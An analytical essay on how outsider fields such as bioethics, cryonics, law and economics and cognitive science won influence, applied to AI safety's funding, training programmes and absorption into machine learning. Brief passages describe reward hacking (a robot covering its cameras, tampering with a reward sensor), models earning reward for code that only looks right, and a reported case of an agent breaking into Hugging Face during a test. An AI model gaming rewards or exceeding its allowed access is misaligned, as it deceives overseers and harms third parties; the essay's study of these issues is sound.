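Few early bioethicists were doctors, yet the field changed what American doctors learn and how hospitals make decisions. Advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology spent decades trying to win over established scientists and mostly failed. AI safety also began largely outside the discipline it needed to influence.

Outsiders come in three kinds, with different weaknesses. The first is the patron's officer with no training in the field, such as Weaver, a mathematician who funded biology, or Karnofsky, who came to AI from evaluating charities. Scientists will talk to these officers because they have money. The officers have difficulty telling good work from bad, but they can hire advisers to help. The second kind, founders without academic standing, have more trouble getting a hearing. Eliezer Yudkowsky taught himself and has no degree, so professors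 had little professional reason to read him. The third kind are recruits from another discipline, such as a theologian who turns to medical ethics or a physicist who takes up AI safety. They know how to do research and often have a career to go back to, but they start out knowing less about the new subject than the people whose work they may criticise.

### How bioethicists took over from doctors

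For most of the twentieth century, American doctors were the presumed authorities on medical ethics, but their profession did little with that authority. From 1903 into the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each physician interpret its ethical principles and judge his own conduct by them. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser finds especially compelling, calls this a self-imposed prohibition on medical ethics. He compares it to the American ban on alcohol, which left a gap in the market for cola makers.

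The gap began to matter in the 1960s, when surgeons transplanted hearts and hospitals had too few dialysis machines for everyone with failing kidneys. Late in the decade, Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether the government needed a formal way to deal with such technologies. Most of the scientists and doctors who testified thought it did not. Owen Wangensteen, a senior surgeon, could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. "The fellow who holds the apple can peel it best," he told the senators, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2005), an advocacy group. *What's the Use?* recounts that the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and Arthur Kornberg of Stanford warned Congress that moralisers would use a commission to obstruct progress. The House of Representatives never took up Mondale's idea.

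Meanwhile, foundations were paying people to study these questions full time. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher, helped found the Hastings Center in 1969. In *The Hastings Center and the early years of bioethics*, Callahan (2011) recalls that the center spent its first years raising money, choosing issues and finding interested people around the country. He adds that he wanted to put his philosophical training to practical use. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation gave Georgetown University $1.35 million to start the Kennedy Institute. *Bioethics Centers* reports that philosophers and theologians made up most of the staff at the early centres, and that lawyers and physicians joined them during the 1970s. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, think bioethics would very likely have been stillborn without foundation and federal money.

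A scandal gave the bioethicists an official role. In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama. Congress did not trust the responsible department to handle this internally, according to *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, and in 1974 it authorised a national commission on research with human subjects. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who had joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, was the main author of the commission's Belmont Report, one of the most influential documents in the field. He also co-wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Because of the foundation's funding, he was in a suitable post at about the time the government needed someone like him.

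Officials then created a steady demand for ethical advice. A later presidential commission published a model bill for setting up hospital ethics committees. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or something equivalent, even if a hospital's surgeons still agreed with Wangensteen.

Medical schools also began to teach ethics, but more slowly than the most quoted figures suggest.

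| Year | Schools counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 94 that replied | None required a course in medical ethics |
| 1985 | Those that replied | 84% taught "human values" in the first two years |
| 1989 | 127 | 43 required a separate course in medical ethics |
| 2000 | 125 | 46 required a separate course, and 104 taught ethics within another required course |
| 2008 | 59 in the data | All required some coursework in bioethics |

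Baker reports that 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984. But *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) gives 84% as the share of responding schools that taught human values in 1985, and *Bioethics Education* describes the figure similarly. All three refer to the first two years of medical school, so Baker was probably relying on the same survey. Human values is a much broader category than a required ethics course. The fairest figure to compare with the zero in 1972 is the 43 schools, or about a third, in 1989.

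That is still fast growth for a subject no school had required 17 years earlier. The later figures depend heavily on what schools were asked. Lakhan and colleagues report that in a survey begun in 2000, 79% of the schools that replied said they required a formal ethics course, although only 46 of 125 reported a separate one that year. The courses covered 39 content areas between them, so bioethicists had got their subject into the medical schools without settling what it should contain. By 2008 the requirement was probably close to universal, though Persad, Elder and colleagues had data from fewer than half of the 125 schools they sent their questionnaire to.

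Evidence from Europe supports Baker's explanation that bioethicists filled a gap doctors had left, because European doctors left no such gap. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no major role. Britain's health service limited dialysis to younger patients without a public debate. Montgomery (2016), in *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*, writes that in the 1970s most people in Britain thought medical ethics was meant to help doctors make better decisions. They saw outsiders who acted as society's conscience as an American trend.

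The historian David Rothman, whom Montgomery also discusses, puts more weight on American politics. Bioethicists defended patients' autonomy while the civil rights movement was challenging authority and the courts were expanding the right to privacy. Something similar happened later in Britain, where the lawyer Ian Kennedy called for outside oversight of medicine in radio lectures in 1980. The idea took hold partly because the Thatcher government wanted to weaken the professions. The two explanations are compatible, since neglect by doctors may explain why outsiders got the job and the politics of the time may explain why people accepted their answers.

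### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonicists store people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, hoping that doctors in the far future can revive them. They have done this since the 1960s, but had stored only about 250 people by around 2015. Molecular nanotechnologists hoped to build tiny machines, called "assemblers", that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow.

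Cryonicists, like the nanotechnologists, courted the public before doing much technical work. This annoyed chemists and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living tissue), because ideas with no compelling scientific support were getting more coverage than their own research. Some of them also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by disparaging the mainstream sciences, which were their most natural source of recruits and funding.

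Cryobiologists fought back, according to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who is not a neutral witness. He says they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They amended their professional societies' bylaws to keep new cryonicists out, and asked some who were already members to resign. They also urged a California funeral board to shut cryonicists down, and threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.

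Nanotechnologists lost control of what "nanotechnology" means. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, observes that most research under the name is now aimed at finding uses for tiny particles or engineering new materials. A government can therefore spend heavily on "nanotechnology" without paying for anything like an assembler.

Muehlhauser thinks cryonics and nanotechnology may both have been unsound ideas. More tact wouldn't have made assemblers possible or repaired a frozen brain, and scientists are supposed to reject proposals they don't believe. Muehlhauser ran MIRI until 2015, so he was well placed to notice mistakes that AI safety might repeat, but he may also have been inclined to see them.

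But if Darwin is right, the cryobiologists also passed over colleagues in their own field for promotion within the societies because those colleagues were associated with cryonics. Someone who believes cryonics won't work has reason to reject a paper about it, but little reason to deny an office to a colleague who does good conventional research. So some of the hostility probably went beyond scientific judgement, though this doesn't show that cryonics would have flourished without it.

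Bioethicists annoyed doctors too, but this did them little lasting harm because courts, legislators and accreditors could give them authority without doctors' approval. Cryonicists needed cryobiologists' knowledge to work out how tissue could survive freezing, and legal authority could not replace it. A new field can safely quarrel with established disciplines if someone else can put its ideas into practice.

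### AI safety before 2015

In its first 15 years, AI safety looked more like nanotechnology than bioethics. MIRI worked outside the universities, and Yudkowsky did much of his writing online for general readers. Bostrom was at Oxford, but he was a philosopher, and *Superintelligence* appeared before there was much experimental work on making learning systems safe. Many machine-learning researchers thought the subject was a distraction. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

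Friction between AI safety and machine-learning researchers never became as bad as it did in cryonics. Machine-learning researchers seem not to have organised to keep AI safety people out, perhaps because there were few of them and the two groups weren't competing for the same money. MIRI's budget was small, and large companies were already funding machine learning.

AI safety researchers had an advantage that the nanotechnologists lacked. Drexler's followers had to show that an assembler could be built, which most chemists doubted. AI safety researchers didn't have to build a powerful AI system to show that one was possible, because machine-learning researchers were already trying to build one. Each success in mainstream AI made it harder to dismiss the outsiders' main assumption, that powerful AI was possible. This removed the easiest reason for ignoring the question of whether such systems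 would be dangerous, though it didn't prove that they would be.

### The turn to mainstream machine learning

AI safety's funders began seriously trying to win over mainstream researchers in 2015, first through the Future of Life Institute's grants and then through a grant for Stuart Russell's centre. Russell's textbook gave him standing among machine-learning researchers that Yudkowsky lacked.

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei had trained as a physicist, so he was himself a recruit from another discipline, but by then he was doing machine-learning research at Google. The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. It uses the example of a cleaning robot to set out five problems:

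- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** People can check only a little of its work, and it has to learn from that how to behave the rest of the time.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
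- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is much the same problem as Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its own reward sensor. Researchers could study the cleaning robot's version on systems they already had, without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also connected each problem to existing work in machine learning and suggested experiments, which was nearly the opposite of what the nanotechnologists had done.

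It is hard to say how much the paper changed. Google's name and the authors' reputations probably helped, and the same arguments from MIRI might have found fewer readers. But machine learning was advancing quickly, so some researchers would have taken up these problems anyway, and Open Philanthropy was already trying to make the subject respectable.

Someone who thinks the dangers that matter are those from far more capable systems could argue that the field won acceptance by moving towards problems the mainstream would eventually have solved without it. A company that sells cleaning robots, for example, already has a commercial reason to work on side effects, because it wants to keep its customers' vases intact. It has less reason to study dangers that would appear only in a far more capable system. Others could reply that methods need testing on real systems, and that researchers can test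 only early versions of a problem. Which side is right depends on how much researchers can learn about later systems from the behaviour of current ones, and in 2016 there was very little evidence on that.

### Training newcomers

AI safety could train people in large numbers once it had research problems that outsiders could learn to work on. The best-documented programme is MATS, whose fellowships usually last ten to twelve weeks and take place in Berkeley or London. MATS counted more than 527 researchers trained between late 2021 and the summer of 2026, and over 200 papers. It held two rounds a year until 2026, when it added an autumn round and tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations. Other programmes include Constellation's Astra Fellowship and one run by Anthropic.

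About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS programme, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short, automated scoring against set criteria reduced the rest to about 600, and mentors ranked those who remained. The programme explicitly welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. Joseph Bloom, who has degrees in computational biology and statistics, went through MATS and now runs the UK AI Security Institute's work on making models transparent. Naci Cankaya came from physics and works at MIRI on ways to verify international agreements about AI.

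Of the alumni who graduated before 2025, 80% work in the field and 10% co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active, according to MATS (2026). More than 200 alumni work at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK institute, Redwood Research and METR. These are the programme's own figures, and people who pass such a selective process might have entered the field anyway. The roughly 480 finalists who did not get a place in 2026 would make a useful comparison group. Marius Hobbhahn says his organisation, Apollo Research, almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because the programme let Apollo's founders get to know one another.

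In 2025 MATS asked its alumni what they had gained. The 123 who chose to reply are probably more successful than the rest. Thirty-two named research skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Résumés, connections and references together got more than twice as many mentions as skill. Founders like Yudkowsky lacked such credentials, and a newcomer from physics needs some way to show employers that the change of subject has worked, though a sceptic could conclude that the programme mostly hands out credentials. About a third of the 106 alumni in the survey's breakdown by cohort also reported a paper at a top conference since the programme, so reviewers outside the safety community had judged at least some of their work.

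Bioethics has become a better comparison for AI safety since 2023, when governments began to set up AI safety institutes and hire people who had already spent years on the subject. Bloom's career resembles Beauchamp's in this respect, as does Paul Christiano's in the United States. In both fields, donors had paid people to develop expertise before officials knew they would need it.

But AI companies have kept more control over safety than American doctors kept over medical ethics. They employ safety researchers, recruit from the same fellowships as everyone else, write their own safety frameworks and decide who may examine their systems. Their position is closer to that of British and Dutch doctors, who kept control of medical ethics by dealing with it themselves. A government can change that, as Congress did in 1974. Laws requiring outside audits would be one way to do this. Without such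 laws, outside researchers need a company's permission to test its unreleased models.

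## Absorption into existing disciplines

Outsiders who win over an established discipline may lose their own field, because the discipline absorbs their work and has no reason to keep it separate. AI safety researchers have partly encouraged this by spending more than ten years trying to interest mainstream machine-learning researchers in their problems. The surest sign of success would be ordinary computer scientists doing the work. Whether that would be a good outcome depends on whether they adopt the field's purpose or only its methods.

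### The signs of absorption

An observer can tell how far a field has been absorbed by checking where its people work, where they publish, who evaluates them, and whether they still ask its founders' original question. Suppose a researcher at an AI safety non-profit invents a way to detect when a language model's answer is false, and a university hires her to teach computer science. She publishes at the main machine-learning conferences, and computer scientists with no special interest in safety decide whether to accept her papers and promote her. By the first three measures, she has been absorbed into machine learning.

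She brings the field's purpose into computer science if she goes on to study whether a far more capable system could fool her detector, but only its method if she spends ten years helping chatbots get fewer dates wrong. The two careers could look identical in a list of jobs and publications, so an observer has to read the work to tell them apart.

### Molecular biology

By the 1950s, when Warren Weaver was steering the Rockefeller Foundation towards agriculture, governments and companies were funding molecular biology on a larger scale. Over that decade and the next, molecular biologists worked out how cells copy their genes and use them to make proteins. Other biologists then took up their approach. According to *Mechanisms in Molecular Biology*, developmental biology, immunology, neurology and microbiology were "going molecular" by the 1970s.

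The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* describes widespread reliance on the field's techniques today. These include gel electrophoresis, which sorts molecules by pulling them through a gel with an electric field, and the polymerase chain reaction, which makes millions of copies of a stretch of DNA. Immunologists can use both regularly without calling themselves molecular biologists.

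The Rockefeller Foundation later used these molecular biology techniques itself, as a way to get better crops. When it began a rice programme in 1984, nobody had a DNA map of rice or knew whether it would accept new genes. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that researchers had mapped the plant's DNA by 1988 and genetically altered it by 1990.

Weaver wanted biologists to answer their questions with the tools of physics and chemistry, so much of his original purpose spread as they adopted those tools. But the subject also narrowed. Olby contrasts the broad conception of molecular biology in the 1930s and 1940s with a narrower one in the 1950s. The narrower conception supported the claim that molecular biology was a new discipline, but it left little room for Weaver's hope of a general science of human beings.

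Molecular biologists also kept a separate identity while other disciplines borrowed their techniques. They had their own institutes, and García Deister argues that Horace Judson's popular history of the field, published in 1979 and full of heroes and discoveries, helped give them a shared sense of who they were. A field can therefore survive even when other disciplines absorb its methods.

### Law and economics

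Henry Manne got economics into American law schools largely by teaching it to existing law professors. He ran seminars lasting several weeks, after which the professors returned to their own schools. A professor of contract law could then apply economics to contracts without changing fields. Manne also ran courses that taught law to economists and economics to federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

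Manne raised money for the Olin Fellows, economics students who went on to take a law degree. Muehlhauser reports that 16 of the 33 fellows got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. Manne also founded the first law-school centre for law and economics, at Miami, and later moved it to Emory and then George Mason University.

Even so, only a few schools had made a permanent place for law and economics by the early 1980s. The Olin Foundation then began paying for programmes and centres at elite schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, which made them easier for the foundation to persuade. Eight more schools, including Stanford and Toronto, followed between 1986 and 1989.

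The ideas were also easy to use. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled winning tenure by pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. At 5% interest, a creditor who waits two years to receive $100 gets only about $91 in today's money. Lawyers could check this kind of reasoning quickly and try it on one old problem after another.

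Baird also remembered major law reviews accepting articles four days after he had the idea for them. His recollection suggests that an older discipline may not impose strict standards on a new field.

In 2008, Steven Teles judged law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law of the previous thirty years, and said it had moved rapidly "from insurgency to hegemony". He was counting adherents with posts in law schools, which is a good sign of absorption but doesn't show whether the movement kept its purpose. The scholars' purpose was to analyse legal rules with economics, so a law school could hardly adopt the method without the purpose. The Olin Foundation's conservative aims were easier to separate from the method, although Muehlhauser thinks the field as a whole still leans right.

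### Cognitive science

Cognitive scientists study the mind by combining several disciplines, usually on the assumption that thinking is a kind of computation. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) recounts first-hand how the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation came to support them. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience and wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. One of its staff was considering recommending an investment in artificial intelligence. Miller, a psychologist, argued "shamelessly" that the money would be spent on computers, and that AI was only one part of a movement involving at least six disciplines, including psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy.

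The foundation accepted his argument and paid for a committee to plan what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Each expert knew his own subject but only two or three interesting findings from elsewhere, so each summarised his own field and the editors "patched together" a report. The committee found established research linking 11 of the 15 possible pairs of its six disciplines. Sloan then gave several universities grants on the condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Seminars and symposia flourished for some years, but the foundation did not follow up.

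Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tried to measure the result by examining who wrote for the journal *Cognitive Science*, which journals it was connected to by citations, where cognitive science faculty had earned their doctorates, and what undergraduates had to study. They concluded that the disciplines had never merged into a coherent field, that cognitive psychology had largely absorbed the research, and that universities did not agree on a curriculum. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, points out that no faculty member in their data had trained in anthropology.

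Several cognitive scientists objected to the standard. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the founders whether they had wanted a unified science. Don Norman replied that he had "most definitely" never expected a single coherent view. Allan Collins said they only thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics dealt with related issues and could use a common journal. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, agrees that many early researchers never meant to create one coherent field.

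Norman and Collins recalled their intentions about forty years later, after Gentner had sent them an article that called their field a failure. Miller wrote about the "original dream of a unified science" in 2003, well before this argument started, though he too had come to prefer the plural, "cognitive sciences". The founders probably never agreed on what they were founding. *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* describes them as unable to agree even on the meanings of key terms.

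In *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) go further and call the field thriving in both research and education. But Gentner and Bender accept that psychology has become too dominant. In Gentner's samples from *Cognitive Science*, psychologists wrote roughly a quarter of the papers in 1978 and over half in 2008. A later study, *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*, found that more than half of authors in flagship journals between 2012 and 2022 worked in psychology departments.

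Psychologists also changed as they took over. Gentner says they can now propose theories of internal mental structures and build intricate computer models, which was much harder when psychology's leaders wanted it to study only behaviour. Much of the founding question has therefore survived inside psychology. But psychologists also brought their own habits to judging the field's work, and Gentner wants reviewers for its journal and conference to stop insisting on experiments with human subjects when a good computer simulation would be enough.

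By contrast, the share of submissions to *Cognitive Science* from AI researchers and other computer scientists fell from 25.3% in the early 2000s to 11.6% in the late 2010s. In the 1980s the journal had published fierce disputes over connectionism, which models thinking with artificial neural networks. Engineers now train vastly larger networks to sell as products, and as Gentner observes, many AI researchers in industry have projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. Neural networks also had origins outside cognitive science, but they are still a good example of a method that became far more successful than the research it was once used for.

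Another part of cognitive science found a new funder. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*, one of Sloan's smaller grants let Michael Gazzaniga start what became cognitive neuroscience, and the James S. McDonnell Foundation began planning a programme in the field some time after a new president took over in 1986.

### AI safety's place in machine learning

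Judging by where people work, AI safety is far from fully absorbed into existing disciplines. About 1,100 people worked at organisations known for safety in the 2025 head count, though it left out many academics. The best-known professors in the field, such as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, hold posts in computer science that they had before donors took an interest in safety. Some of Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants have gone to independent organisations like Redwood Research and Resolution.

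Many newcomers to AI safety also train outside universities, in short fellowships that do not lead to a degree. Someone who finishes one can get a job at a safety organisation, but would usually need a doctorate to become a professor. This will limit how many permanent academic posts safety researchers can fill until universities offer many more doctoral places in the subject.

AI safety still lacks a leading journal of its own. Its researchers publish both at machine-learning conferences, where reviewers may have no tie to the safety community, and on online forums, where they mostly write for one another. About a third of the MATS alumni in the 2025 survey breakdown reported having a paper at a top conference.

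An annual count of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) could miss absorption, because successful ideas tend to lose their label. Bender makes this point about anthropology, whose "watermark" fades once other fields adopt its ideas. She cites an article in *Cognitive Science* with 51 sources, more than half of them anthropological. Only two of those had appeared in anthropology journals, so a count by journal would have missed the rest. A safety idea that began as a forum post would be at least as hard to trace. A fall in labelled safety papers could mean that researchers had lost interest or that they now used the ideas without comment.

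Absorption of methods has gone furthest inside the companies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to create, is part of ordinary product development. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

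*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

The formula does not depend on why people prefer an answer, so a company can use the same procedure to make a model more careful about dangerous chemistry or more charming. Safety researchers face the harder question of what happens when people can no longer judge the answers. If a model writes 10,000 lines of code that raters cannot check, the raters may reward code that only looks right. Widespread use of the method does not answer that question, but it gives more people a practical reason to work on it.

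### The case for absorption

Universities could give AI safety researchers an income that does not depend on the next grant, which donors rarely do. If endowing a professorship costs roughly $5 million, the $160 million that Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution could have paid for 32. At a payout of 4% a year, each endowment would provide $200,000 a year for as long as the university lasted. The professors could criticize Coefficient Giving's strategy without risking their jobs.

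Permanent posts would also let professors change the subject. A professor appointed to study the control of very capable systems might decide after five years that medical imaging was more interesting, and the donor could do nothing about it. An independent laboratory can also hire a team at once and concentrate on one plan, which matters if dangerous systems will be built soon, but permanent posts are a better investment if the work will take decades.

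Absorption would also have the advantage of stricter review. Critics have complained that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find hidden aims in AI systems. Referees who don't share those authors' friends or expectations would be more likely to ask whether a simpler explanation fits. If the results survived, policymakers would have more reason to believe them.

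But a discipline's strict standards can still suit a question badly. Psychologists who demand human experiments may reject a useful simulation, and machine-learning referees might demand better scores on existing tests from a paper about systems that nobody has built yet. Safety researchers could respond by choosing problems that fit the tests. Some would learn to ask clearer questions, but others would drop the questions that brought them into the field.

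### How the concern could disappear

A field can lose control of its standards while it is still gaining supporters. In a hypothetical case, 200 researchers use a safety method, and 120 of them (60%) are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. The method then becomes popular, and 300 of its 2,000 users (15%) have that concern. The number of concerned researchers has more than doubled, but they are now a minority.

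Now suppose a conference picks three reviewers for each paper at random from the method's users. If a fraction *p* of the users are concerned with catastrophic risk, the chance that at least two of the three reviewers are is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If 60% of a field's researchers prioritize catastrophic risk, a paper on the subject with three randomly chosen reviewers has about a 65% chance of getting a mostly sympathetic panel. If the share falls to 15%, the chance falls to about 6%, even if nobody opposes the concern. Separate workshops or a dedicated journal would protect this work, but would somewhat reduce the outside scrutiny that made absorption attractive.

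A simpler reason company teams may drop the concern is that many safety methods also improve products. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, and developers might come to use "alignment" to mean little more than following instructions. The word would then survive as "nanotechnology" did, as a name for useful work that has little to do with what the field's founders wanted.

The best evidence of this would come from comparing safety researchers' work in the three years before and after they moved into computer science departments or product teams. If most of them stopped studying how a method might fail in a more capable system, while similar colleagues at safety organisations continued, the new employers would be a likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the researchers who leave may be those already losing interest.

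One could also read a random sample of each year's papers that use a safety method, whatever name they give it, and check whether they test it against a system that is trying to evade it. Both the number and the share of papers that do this matter. A falling share could be harmless dilution, but a falling number while AI research is growing rapidly would be a much worse sign.

Companies' motives are clearest in how they treat safety methods that make a product slower or more expensive. They will adopt a technique that makes models both safer and more pleasant to use, so its success shows little about why they adopted it. If they repeatedly passed over such slower or more expensive methods when outside tests had found them more effective against serious dangers, they would have kept only the profitable part of the field.

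Researchers might also abandon the concern because they had good evidence against it. Biologists gave up on the radiation that dividing cells were supposed to emit, and Rockefeller funding should not have kept them looking for it. If AI researchers stopped worrying about catastrophic failures for a similar reason, they could cite the experiments or arguments that had changed their minds, and people who still worried could try to answer them. If researchers just stopped publishing on the original problems while those problems remained unsolved, they would have neglected the question without settling it.

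## From philanthropic money to government and company money

Warren Weaver himself planned the Rockefeller Foundation's exit from molecular biology. Research in the field had sped up during the Second World War, and this attracted government and company money. He urged the foundation to turn to agriculture, where plant breeders could use the new biology against hunger. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation put its agricultural programme in his natural sciences division, rather than under health or social science, because it drew on biological research.

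The new funders mostly shared the old one's goals. Drug companies and health agencies could both use better ways to study proteins, and neither stood to lose much if the research succeeded. AI safety is also starting to get money from governments and companies, but an AI company can lose a great deal if a researcher shows that its product is dangerous.

### The end of the single officer

Weaver expected to hire new staff after the war, so in 1946 he wrote a booklet on how to give money to scientists. Barany (2018), in *A postwar guide to winning a science grant*, uses it to show that one officer's opinion could decide whether an application succeeded. Yet Weaver advised officers to talk about a "committee" that did not exist, so that applicants would not expect too much of the person they had met. He also told them never to explain a rejection. He preferred sitting on a laboratory stool and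 smoking with a scientist to reading experts' evaluations, which he compared to "buying out of a catalogue".

This method built his prejudices into the grants. Weaver assumed a woman would marry and leave science, making her expected career about half as long as a man's. She therefore needed a considerably stronger case to win a fellowship. He applied similar reasoning to anyone whose race, religion or politics might lead other people to hold them back. Rejected applicants could not challenge any of this because they were told only that the committee had declined.

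Government funding soon far exceeded what the foundations could offer, and the new agencies received far more applications than one officer could judge by visiting laboratories. Many of the people who designed these agencies had dealt with private foundations and kept some of their practices. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, still tells the panels that choose its graduate fellows to fund the person, not the project. But review by panel gives any one official much less power. If an agency funds only proposals that average at least 7 out of 10, a strange idea that gets a 10 from one reviewer and a 5 from each of three others averages 6.25 and is rejected. Weaver might have funded it because he was enthusiastic about it, but he might equally have turned down a good proposal from a woman whom three of the four reviewers would have backed.

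AI safety's grantmakers still rely more on their own judgement, as Weaver did, than on the kind of peer review the NSF uses. Researchers who find Coefficient Giving's judgement too personal might therefore welcome government money, even though peer review could make the field's more unusual ideas harder to fund.

### Government money for AI safety

Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That annual budget, roughly $89 million, is about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, which tests the most powerful models before companies release them (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Professional Security's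 *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same government budget set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation got $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a safety researcher costs $600,000 a year, an estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, that would pay for about 17 researchers and no computing. The centre pays government salaries, so it can employ more people than that, but it has trouble attracting them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in the private sector. People on short tours may end up testing models made by their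 former or future employers.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis. In July 2026 the bill offered $20 million a year, though Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. By late November the proposed funding had risen to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and Republicans hoped to pass the bill before Democrats took over the House in January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

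The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme combined philanthropic and government money. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023), listed Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures alongside the NSF. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for the NSF to pass on to researchers, and in June 2024 Cooper (2024) reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy helped choose the subject, but projects had to pass the NSF's own review. According to one award notice, copied by Grant Engine, the NSF applied its usual criteria of intellectual merit and broader impact to a proposal that included tests on small autonomous racing cars. Cars that learn to drive raise a legitimate safety problem, but they are far from the superhuman systems that worried Karnofsky. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

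Britain's Alignment Project has an even wider mix of funders. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million fund. The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. If the first 60 projects used the whole fund, they would get an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000, which is fairly close to one of Weaver's project grants in today's money. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a second round for the summer, so the first grants may have been smaller.

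### Company money and compulsory customers

AI companies spent somewhere between $55 million and $224 million on safety staff in 2025, depending on who is counted. Companies report much larger sums when they count their own products as gifts. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical help, for water utilities, power grids, community banks and similar organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* notes that the company had faced more scrutiny since one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The help may be very useful to a small water company. It also brings OpenAI new users, and OpenAI largely determines the gift's stated value because it sets the price of the tools.

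Britain accepted a similar arrangement for its biosecurity programme. The government contributed £165 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and a laboratory can't spend them on a rival's model or a biologist's salary.

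Legislators can also create customers for safety work, as the body that accredits American hospitals did for bioethicists in 1988. Illinois did this with its 2026 audit requirement. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to make companies report more safety incidents and submit to audits when they use AI systems to help build new ones, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such laws would give safety researchers an income that doesn't depend on donors and lasts as long as the laws do.

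An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses the auditor. Suppose a firm audits four AI companies, each of which pays it the same fee. If one of them responds to a harsh report by hiring another auditor, the firm loses a quarter of its income. If a regulator assigns the auditors and collects the fees, a company can't threaten to switch. An audit law that lets companies choose their auditors could enlarge the field but make auditors more reluctant to criticize the companies.

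### Two kinds of capture

A field can be captured by its patron or by the industry it studies. The John A. Hartford Foundation could have captured geriatrics only as a patron, because it did not run nursing homes. The early conservative law firms relied on local businessmen and came close to being captured by industry.

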